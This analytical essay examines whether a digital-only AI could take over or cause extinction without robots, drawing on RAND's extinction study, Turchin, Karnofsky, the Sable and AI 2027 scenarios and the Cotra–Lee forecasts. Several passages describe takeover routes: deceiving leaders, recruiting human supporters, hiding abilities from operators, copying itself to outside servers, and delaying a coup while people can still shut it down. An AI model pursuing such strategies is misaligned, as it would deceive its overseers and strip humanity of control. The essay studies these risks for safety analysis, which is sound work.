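Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that the physical economy will speed up after AI research does, and more slowly at first. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers. Robots would replace those workers only in the second stage, when factories could build more factories. The paper argues that the first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That seems very fast, but even a much smaller increase would let AI transform industry before it had capable robots. People would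 still be doing the physical work at that point and could refuse to continue.

### Taking power through supporters

Political leaders rarely do the physical work of seizing power, so an AI might not have to either. It could raise money, find sympathizers and plan a campaign, while people held the offices and commanded the police. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risk, suggests that an AI could take over a country by secretly advising a candidate who wins an election, running an electronic system of government, or staging a military coup.

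Turchin doubts that one method would work everywhere at the same time. A secret adviser might suit a dictatorship, while a democracy would need a candidate who could win votes. An AI that took over one country might therefore have to wait before taking over another, and rival AI systems could use the delay to take over other countries themselves.

The AI would also depend on its supporters' loyalty. A general who captured a capital on its advice would command the soldiers, and could order them to shut down its data centre. The AI might protect itself by keeping copies of itself abroad, or by becoming so useful that nobody wanted to remove it. Some human rulers stay in power for decades even though they too depend on people who could overthrow them.

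Good robots would weaken this check on an AI's power, because whoever controls a robot guard's software controls the guard. RAND warns that a single software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. These robots might not need much dexterity to be dangerous. Robots already move around better than they handle objects, so they may be able to patrol a street well before they can repair a power station.

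### Biological attack

An attacker could plan a biological attack and do some of the research on a computer, but would have to get materials, work in a laboratory and release what they made in the physical world. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI may make information easier to get, but that an attacker would still need materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how. Suppliers and governments can interfere with each of these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

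The best experimental evidence fits this view. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, language models gave beginners at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. But the trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has practical skills and might mainly lack ideas or specialist knowledge that an AI could supply.

An AI would find it easiest to work with a person who already wants to cause harm. The AI wouldn't have to deceive that person, who would probably also hide the plan from others. The same physical steps are therefore a weaker barrier to human misuse of AI than to an AI acting alone, which would have to find skilled people and either persuade them or hide the purpose of their work.

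### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed attempt to work out what an AI would physically have to do to kill everyone. Lead author Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction if some people survived.

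The first scenario was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways in which the study thought AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons:

- A government could deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions.
- An AI could deceive leaders, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data such as a fake warning signal.
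- An AI could take control without permission, most likely through computer connections.

None of these requires a robot. Even so, the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Humanity would survive because of its numbers and the limits of the weapons, so giving the AI better physical abilities would make little difference. Almost anyone would still call the number of deaths catastrophic.

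The second scenario was a pandemic. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be close to 100% lethal. Communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle.

The number of survivors can be written as

$$S=N\,[\,u+(1-u)(1-L)\,],$$

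where $N$ is the world's population, $u$ is the fraction of people the disease never reaches, and $L$ is the fraction of infected people it kills. Take $N$ as 8.2 billion. If everyone catches the disease and $L$ is 99.99%, then 820,000 people survive. If the disease kills everyone who catches it but one person in a thousand avoids infection, 8.2 million survive. Better biological research could raise $L$, but someone or something would still have to reach the people who had shut themselves away. This is where a lack of physical ability would matter most.

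The study therefore concluded that the AI would have to act further after the pandemic, with help from people or generally capable robots. Drones might do some of the work. But as people died, the power stations and data centres the AI relied on would almost certainly stop working. The team could neither show that this scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, or deliberate damage to the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live.

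The study calls this a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to its hypothesis, but could not identify how AI would be instrumental in it. Workers at existing factories could do the physical work if they didn't know its purpose. Secrecy would be the greater difficulty, because production on that scale would be very hard to hide from international monitors.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that without any one of them it would fail:

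| Requirement | Kind of ability |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | A goal, which needs no physical ability |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Mostly digital, if the systems accept commands |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Digital |
| Survival without human maintainers | Physical |

The study treats the four as requirements for a single AI, but they partly conflict. While the AI depends on people for repairs, killing them would destroy it too. An AI that meant to survive would first have to build the machinery to maintain itself without people, which would give them more time to discover its plans.

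The requirements are also less strict if an AI combines methods. According to the study, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons destroyed the places where people survived, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But the study found extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless someone deliberately aimed for it.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes stopping AI development, because he thinks people care too much about its benefits to give them up over a very uncertain danger. He recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, and better pandemic monitoring.

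### Control can be lost long before extinction

Critics replied within weeks that the study had used the wrong threshold. They objected that a very capable AI wouldn't have to limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. They also argued that people who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. They cited the Netherlands in 1940, where the German bombing of Rotterdam was enough to bring about a surrender after killing about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million.

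According to the critics, an AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked. It could order some people to attack others, or trick people into making weapons. This is a strong answer to RAND's fourth requirement, because an AI that ruled people wouldn't need machines to replace them before it took power. It could have people build those machines afterward.

The Dutch example is weaker because the bombing came during a ground invasion. The German army had entered the country four days earlier, had overrun much of it and was already fighting inside Rotterdam. About 2,300 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. Adding them to the dead of Rotterdam raises the share of the population killed to nearly 0.04%. That is still tiny, but the soldiers died fighting an army that was ready to occupy the country.

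German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, roughly 0.09% of the population. That is seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, yet Britain didn't surrender. The two countries differed in many ways, but one obvious difference is that no German army had landed in Britain. Japan surrendered in 1945 before anyone had invaded its main islands, but by then it had lost more than two million people, and its enemies had armies ready to occupy it.

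A digital-only attacker could threaten people by repeatedly shutting down power, water or payments. To make them surrender, it would have to identify itself and convince them that the attacks would stop if they obeyed. RAND's players couldn't agree on a response without knowing who was attacking, and a country in that position wouldn't know whom to surrender to. If the AI identified itself, people would know what to look for and which computers to disconnect.

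An AI would also need someone to enforce its orders. The Germans governed the Netherlands largely through the existing Dutch civil service, which suggests an occupier can manage with relatively few people of its own. But they had soldiers to send when officials refused. An AI without human or robot forces could punish disobedience only from a distance, and many of its available attacks would damage the networks and power supplies it needed.

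The example shows that a victor may have to kill very few people, but it doesn't show that an attacker without an army could win. A digital-only AI would first have to recruit an army, though it would be in a much stronger position if it had enough human supporters. Loss of control can also be passive, with no attack at all. The critics are right that extinction is too high a threshold for judging the danger.

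### Four views of a takeover

People who agree about what AI can do on a computer still disagree about whether it could take over. The table compares four well-known positions.

| | Abilities assumed | Who does the physical work at first | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | About human level, in enormous numbers | Human allies and machines already under AI control | Shutdown before it has a secure base |
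| Yudkowsky and Soares | Far above human level | A few helpers, perhaps unaware of the purpose | Its operators finding out what it can do before it escapes |
| Turchin | Short of superintelligence | Supporters in one country | Discovery while it builds robots |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Far more advanced than in 2025 | People and organizations that choose to use it | Human control over how AI is used |

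Karnofsky's argument depends on numbers. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Suppose that training it takes $10^{30}$ calculations and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of combined working time, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they all cooperate against humanity.

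In Karnofsky's account, the AIs need no bodies at the start. They recruit people through promises, threats or deception, and these people rent property where the AIs can run safely. Or the AIs secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. They build factories, robots and weapons only later. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack Earth over the internet.

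The comparison makes the danger easy to imagine, but it leaves out that people could enter the buildings that house an AI's computers and try to switch them off. Nobody on Earth could do anything similar to the people on the other planet. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find a way around it. He also expects warning signs, but doubts that they would be enough, because revolutions can turn into open fighting very quickly. The systems of late 2026 fall short of his starting point, since they still fail at much of what remote workers do.

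The scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on superior intelligence. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* summarizes this fictional story, in which a company trains an AI called Sable. Sable realizes that its operators would shut it down if they knew what it could do, so it hides its abilities and copies itself to outside servers. It then engineers a virus that causes widespread cancer, and people come to depend on treatments that AI designs.

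The disease deals with the conflict in RAND's requirements, because Sable can harm humanity and still have human maintainers. People who need new treatments to stay alive have a strong reason to keep the computers running. Yudkowsky and Soares think a few human assistants could be enough for laboratory work. They add in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that companies may themselves put AI in charge of fleets of robots, and that the longer AI takes to become smart enough to misuse robots, the more of them will be available.

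Even when the steps in a story fit together, the story can't show how likely each one is. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the book's argument urgent but poorly developed. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes on its video version, says that Sable has abilities the leading models of the time lacked but that models could plausibly gain within a few years.

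Turchin wanted a scenario that would persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is possible. He leaves out the self-copying microscopic machines (nanotechnology) that some earlier scenarios used to explain how an AI could do without people. His AI takes over one country through people it controls, builds a robot economy there, and then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

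He separates three outcomes. An AI could rule over living people without robots, because those people would do the work. It could also kill everyone and itself without robots. But to kill everyone and carry on afterwards, it would need machines that don't depend on people. The third claim is hard to dispute. The second conflicts with RAND's finding that some people would survive the first attack and the AI would have to keep working to reach them. RAND's position seems stronger, unless an AI could set off something like the geoengineering scenario, which would go on killing people after the AI had stopped.

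Turchin admits his AI would be most vulnerable while it built its robots. The robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and chip factories would be the main difficulty. He suggests the work might take about a year but gives no calculation. So much construction also seems hard to hide.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability doesn't automatically bring power. Their original essay, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), splits "intelligence" into capability and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. For example, an AI may be capable of running a chemical plant without having permission to operate a single valve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the software, so an AI can't remove them by redesigning itself. They also think people can keep AI under control even if its goals are imperfect, and that doing so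 doesn't look especially hard.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that people will adopt advanced AI slowly and that control is enough without making the AI's goals safe. Recent experience gives these objections some support, since Andon Labs put AI managers in charge of staff and an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a robot arm. A limit on what an AI can do offers little protection if people remove it whenever that seems useful or interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people chose to do these things and could have chosen otherwise. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

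Slow adoption does not protect against a criminal with an AI system, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, but it gives more protection against an AI that would have to gain control of the economy step by step.

All four positions are compatible with today's AI being clumsy, and all accept that a digital system needs people or machines to act for it. They disagree about whether people would notice a hostile AI and withdraw their help before it could manage without them. Karnofsky thinks enough AIs could find a safe base in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a much smarter AI could keep people cooperating without their understanding why. Turchin thinks secrecy might last long enough, but that the construction period would be a serious risk for the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control over what AI is allowed to do.

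Tests of dexterity can't settle that disagreement, which is mostly about human vigilance and the AI's ability to deceive. But if companies fill factories, power stations and warehouses with better robots that AI can run, AI will depend less on human help that people could withdraw, even if nobody intended to give it that kind of power.

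## How long would a digital AI depend on human labour?

AI systems run on chips that fail and electricity from power stations that people operate and repair. If everyone died tomorrow, today's systems would probably stop soon afterwards. Ajeya Cotra of METR and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long this dependence will last in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine in 2026. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not end within ten years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years.

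### What self-sufficient AI would need

In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because she finds "AGI" too vague to forecast. She defines this as a set of AI systems with enough chips, factories, power and robots to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

| Need | Work the machines would have to do alone |
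|---|---|
| Power | Run and maintain power stations and the grid, and build more |
| Repair | Fix or replace worn-out chips, buildings and machines |
| Mining | Dig up raw materials, such as the very pure quartz that chip making requires |
| Chip making | Make silicon wafers, print circuits on them and look after the machines that do the printing |
| Robots | Do all of this work and build more robots |

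At first, the AIs could make more copies without new hardware by improving their software, but eventually they would run out of improvements. To keep going indefinitely, they would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out, and survive hazards such as their own pollution and geomagnetic storms.

Whether AI is self-sufficient under this definition depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is. If an AI could run a power station through robots but people still did the job, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it to last no more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chip makers would want to automate their own work as soon as they could.

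In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she divides the path to full automation into three stages. Today, chip production would stop without people. "Adequacy" begins when some production would continue without them. At "parity", removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output.

Adequacy might not be enough for an AI to survive without people. Suppose 20% of chips fail each year, and machines working alone can replace only 5%. Some production would continue without people, but the stock of chips would shrink by about 15% a year.

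### Control could come before independence

Like RAND, Cotra thinks AIs that wanted to keep running would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone. She also thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while people still did essential physical work. The AIs might even become self-sufficient by manipulating or forcing people into building what they needed.

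The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in 2025. In the scenario's December 2027, an AI called Agent-5 is within a few months of becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could still "pull the plug". Its dependence on people discourages an open attack, but doesn't stop it from gaining influence. The story is fiction, but it shows why a forecast of when AI will become self-sufficient isn't a forecast of how long people will stay in control. Cotra herself warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking safety measures.

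### Ten years or fifty?

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Less than 10% |
| Within 20 years | More likely than not | Less than 10% |
| Never | No figure given | 10–20% |
| What mainly holds robots back | Their control software | Their hands, durability and repair costs |
| Could a few thousand people be enough to fill the gaps? | Plausibly | No |

Lee bases his forecast partly on seeing robots spread more slowly than he expected. Around 2020 he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at walking pace. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major breakthrough as far as he could tell.

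Cotra expects companies to automate physical and mental work at the same time, and AI to become much more intelligent along the way. Her forecast therefore depends on AI progress that hasn't happened yet, while Lee's depends on robots continuing to spread as slowly as they have in the past.

An older estimate was more pessimistic than either. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone, and concluded that complete independence could take more than a century without human help. This is very weak evidence about dates, because the difficulty ratings came from the language models of the time, using a scale whose top level meant "over a century".

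### Bad brains or bad bodies?

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is their "brains". If she is right, better software could make existing robot bodies useful quite suddenly. Recent evidence supports her to some extent. A remote human operator can use a robot to load a dishwasher even though software can't yet control that robot well, and language models became much better at controlling robots in the autumn of 2026.

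Lee thinks robot bodies are also inadequate. Their hands are far less capable than human ones, and he considers energy use, reliability and repair costs just as important. A prototype might run for an hour or two on one battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Better control software may reduce wear, but not enough to make a motor last for years.

Durability matters a great deal because it determines how many robots are working at any one time. If a factory makes $P$ robots a year and each lasts $L$ years, then with steady production the number in service is

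$$N=P\times L.$$

If factories make 100 million robots a year and each robot lasts five years, there will eventually be 500 million robots working at once. If a motor in each robot's elbow fails after a week and nobody repairs it, there will be fewer than two million.

Cotra asks whether, once production of good robots starts to double regularly, we should extrapolate the trend as people do with solar panels. Lee agrees that costs tend to fall predictably as production grows, but he thinks reliability is less predictable. He points out that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could say how long the remaining improvements would take.

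He accepts that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. This weakens his objection about hands but makes durability even more important.

Cotra thinks very intelligent AI might also avoid the need for ordinary robots by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so this possibility adds uncertainty to both forecasts without favouring either.

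### The knowledge inside chip factories

Lee asks us to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of the workers' knowledge has never been written down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that one machine needs unusual settings to avoid a fault.

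Cotra gives two reasons why AI might not have this problem. Companies could train AI on the technicians' work before the AI had to do it alone, because automating that work would be profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee isn't sure how much profit there would be. Factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, and many of the remaining staff fix machines when something unusual happens. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build more chip factories in the United States. If demand for chips keeps rising, a company that could run a factory without those people would have a large advantage.

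That is a good answer for the chip factories, but a weaker one for their suppliers. Chip making relies on thousands of products, and few companies will spend heavily to automate production of an obscure valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such jobs, much as one language model learned to write essays, hold conversations and program. So her answer on tacit knowledge also depends on robots becoming far more versatile than they are now.

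### Thousands of people or many millions?

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. She thinks that number could plausibly fall to a few thousand people, working alongside millions of robots, before it reaches zero. Lee thinks the last people will be much harder to replace because their work is so scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables, and fix problems at a particular mine in Chile.

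A robot that does 99% of a job doesn't necessarily remove 99% of the workers. Suppose a site needs a person only occasionally but can't wait when it does. Staffing it around the clock takes about four full-time workers, because a week has 168 hours. At 100,000 scattered sites, that is about 400,000 people, even if each has very little to do. A planner could reduce the number by keeping spare machines or letting repairs wait, but cutting it to a few thousand would probably require redesigning much of the supply chain.

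The number of people an AI depends on matters for a takeover. An AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep a whole society working, while one that needs a few thousand might manage with willing helpers or prisoners. Cotra would like researchers to map every step of AI production, count the people each step needs and track how the total changes.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Before robots can do everything, AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, seeing what they see and explaining each movement. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines companies paying millions of people to work this way in special economic zones. Someone who knew nothing about construction would point a phone at the job and hear where each part goes.

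Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost. He expects such a society would need tens of millions of workers, and hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Workers directed by an AI would have to wear a camera throughout the shift, follow instructions quickly and trust what the AI told them about dangers they might not understand. They would also need the strength, stamina and hand control to carry out the instructions. In the 2025 laboratory trial, access to language models gave beginners at most a modest advantage, although live video coaching might work better. The baristas in Stockholm could correct their AI manager because they knew eggs explode in a high-speed oven. Workers who didn't know the job and did exactly as instructed would carry out the AI's mistakes too.

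Forethought reached its estimate of a tenfold rise in physical output under AI direction by multiplying three gains:

$$2\ \text{(better workers)}\times 3\ \text{(better-run firms)}\times 2\ \text{(more manual workers)}=12,$$

which it rounds to ten. The last factor comes from office workers moving into manual jobs.

The factor of three for better-run firms looks too high. It assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best, which are about three times as productive. Part 3 of Damon Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites research in which management, research spending, computing and workers' education explained only about a third of the productivity differences between factories. Much of the rest came from things like location, pricing and measurement error, which an AI manager couldn't fix. With a factor of 1.5 instead of three, the total gain would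 still be sixfold.

### From 10,000 robots a year to 100 million

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and the number keeps doubling. Reaching 100 million a year takes

$$\log_2\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000}=\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3\ \text{doublings}.$$

That is about 13 years at one doubling a year, and a little under seven years at two. Lee guesses it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, so he doesn't need to assume unusually slow growth. He and Cotra disagree largely about when to start counting. Cotra thinks today's humanoids may already be good enough to start the trend, while Lee thinks nobody has built the prototype yet.

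Actual production has recently grown at the faster rate. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, it would pass 100 million a year in about 2032. But they call the trend "probably anomalous" because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. That kind of demand can't grow to 100 million robots a year.

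The sum also leaves out limits on parts and factories. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Production would reach that limit after five doublings. Manufacturers can expand, but a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

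Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful and demand surged at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Doubling every six months would give about 16 million in 2030, but anything above 15 million would require unusual luck. If production reached 1.5 to 3 million and then doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2036 or early 2037.

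Other omissions make the calculation too pessimistic. Much physical work doesn't need a humanoid. Factories already make about 570,000 robot arms and 33 million wheeled robots a year, though most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners. Robots could also help build more robots. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this out because it would matter only after people had deployed many capable robots.

But the number of robots doesn't show how much work they can do. A hundred million robots that can't load a dishwasher wouldn't make AI self-sufficient.

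### If robots could build more robots

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, each new robot can help build more. Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has studied in much more detail how fast this growth could be. Kokotajlo expects a very fast build-up. Even his team's plan for a deliberate slowdown, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), includes rapid growth.

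| Account | What grows | Assumed pace |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, May 2025 | Robots that can do all physical work | Doubles in about a year at first, eventually in days or weeks |
| Kokotajlo, September 2025 | An economy that superintelligent AI directs | About five times as fast as American mobilization in the Second World War, with a later limit of weeks or even hours per doubling |
| Binder, Part 1, 2026 | A fully automated economy using present methods | Doubles in about a year |
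| Binder, Part 2, 2026 | Energy output, starting from today's economy | Doubles in about four years, then again in about two |
| Binder, Part 3, 2026 | An automated economy that redesigns production around cheap robot labour | Doubles in four to eight months |
| *AI 2040*, 2026 | The economy under an American–Chinese agreement | Growth "roughly doubling every year" |

The wording in the last row comes from *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* and presumably means that the economy doubles each year.

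Forethought estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year or less. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots that quickly, companies would have to build new factories in weeks, so Forethought adjusts its estimate for construction time, as well as for savings on human designers and managers.

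Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American government records of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. From these, Binder calculates how fast the economy could reproduce its own machinery if it needed no human workers and reinvested everything it made. If the growth rate is $g$ per year, the doubling time is $\ln 2/g$. With factories running day and night, and allowances for robots, computing, costlier mining and construction delays, $g$ is 0.59, so

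$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{0.59}\approx 1.2\ \text{years}.$$

If people consumed a large share of the output, as he thinks they might, each doubling would take about 2.2 years.

Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. This seems a little too strong given his Part 1 figures, in which the higher cost lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, before allowances for mining and construction. That is still very fast compared with today's economy, which takes decades to double.

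Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is more useful for estimating dates because it starts with today's economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for the fastest growth. In its model, the first doubling of energy output therefore takes about four years, and the number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years.

Kokotajlo's comparison with wartime implies much faster growth. He imagines companies converting car factories to make robots, as American manufacturers switched to military production. Denain and Rivière report that American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, which means it doubled about every eight months. Five times that rate would mean doubling about every seven weeks. Kokotajlo bases his lower limit of weeks or hours on grass and algae, which show that living things can grow that fast but not that anyone could design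 machines that do.

The forecasters have revised some of their figures. Binder lowered his Part 1 growth rates slightly in May 2026 after correcting the robot and computing costs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 in the original *AI 2027* story, and AI automates most of the economy by about 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added that their own median dates for AGI had ranged from 2028 to 2035, later than in the story. By September 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2029, and *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. Binder's correction slightly slows the robot build-up, while the later dates for AGI and superintelligence only delay its start.

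### How much would construction slow it down?

The neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu expect physical limits to matter much more. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare AI to a baseball player, who can hit more balls with a better brain but will never be able to reach some of them. They argue that extra intelligence likewise adds less and less if factories and machines don't grow with it. They point out that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average, and that new medical treatments require slow trials on people.

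Binder's Part 3 includes a simple model that can test the point about construction. Suppose factories produce new capital worth a fraction $a$ of their own value each year, and the new capital takes $\tau$ years to become useful. The growth rate $g$ then satisfies

$$g=a\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

Companies spend the money gradually during construction, so Binder counts only about half the building time as delay, or about one year for a project that takes 25.6 months. The table shows the effect on an ordinary automated economy and on one ten times as productive.

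| New capital made each year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of existing capital | 10 months | 17 months |
| 800% of existing capital | 1 month | 5 months |

Today's construction times would therefore slow Binder's one-year doubling but not prevent it. They would rule out doubling every few weeks unless the AI found ways to build much faster. Körding and Marinescu's argument works well against the most extreme forecasts but less well against moderate ones. The medical trials they mention would delay new drugs but not chip production.

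Their broader argument assumes that physical capacity grows slowly. That is reasonable while human workers are essential, but it wouldn't hold if robots could build more robots. Binder instead assumes that AI has already automated human labour, and admits that people who expect slow growth may be right to doubt this. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder's calculations begin at the point that Lee expects to take decades to reach, so they can't show whether Lee or Cotra is right about when that point will come.

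Rapid growth also wouldn't make AI independent of human labour straight away. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move from the automated tasks to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. An economy that size would be mostly robotic, but it would still stop if the people doing the last task refused to work. Binder thinks engineers will probably have automated that task by then, while Lee expects the last few tasks to be the hardest to automate.

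## How should tests and safety rules treat the two kinds of ability?

Tests and safety rules should treat dangerous online abilities and robot control separately, because a model can be alarmingly good at one while still poor at the other. The leading AI companies already test for dangerous online abilities, but their published safety rules barely mention robots. Neither a single overall score nor a limit based on how well a model predicts text would fill that gap.

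### What the companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities and describes the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The OpenAI rows in the table come from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the last row comes from the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

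| Company | Dangerous ability | Could a digital-only system have it? | Robots or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Yes, by advising them | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Yes, if a team does the laboratory work | Not mentioned |
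| Anthropic | Sabotage by a misaligned system that people rely on heavily | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Automating research in key fields | Yes | Robotics is one of the fields |
| OpenAI | Helping to create biological or chemical threats | Yes, by helping a novice or an expert | The highest level includes AI that runs the equipment itself |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks | Yes | Industrial systems, as targets |
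| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, undermining human control | Yes | No threshold for robot control |

GPT-6 Astra has already crossed one of these thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rated the model "Critical", the company's highest level, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. The same model had trouble fitting a puzzle piece into a slot, so a rule that applied only to AI that was good at everything would not have covered it.

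OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework as Astra approached the Critical level.

A model might meet either of the two standards that mention robots or laboratory equipment without having physical skill. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that could do the work of robotics researchers, so a model might reach it by designing an excellent robot hand that it could not control. Under this threshold, Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research. OpenAI's highest biological level can apply to a model that, once connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. If an automated laboratory that accepts written commands is enough, as it might be, the model would not need to know how to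 control a gripper.

This emphasis on online abilities is mostly sensible, since few of the main threats require an AI to be good with robots. But omissions in company frameworks can carry over into laws. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

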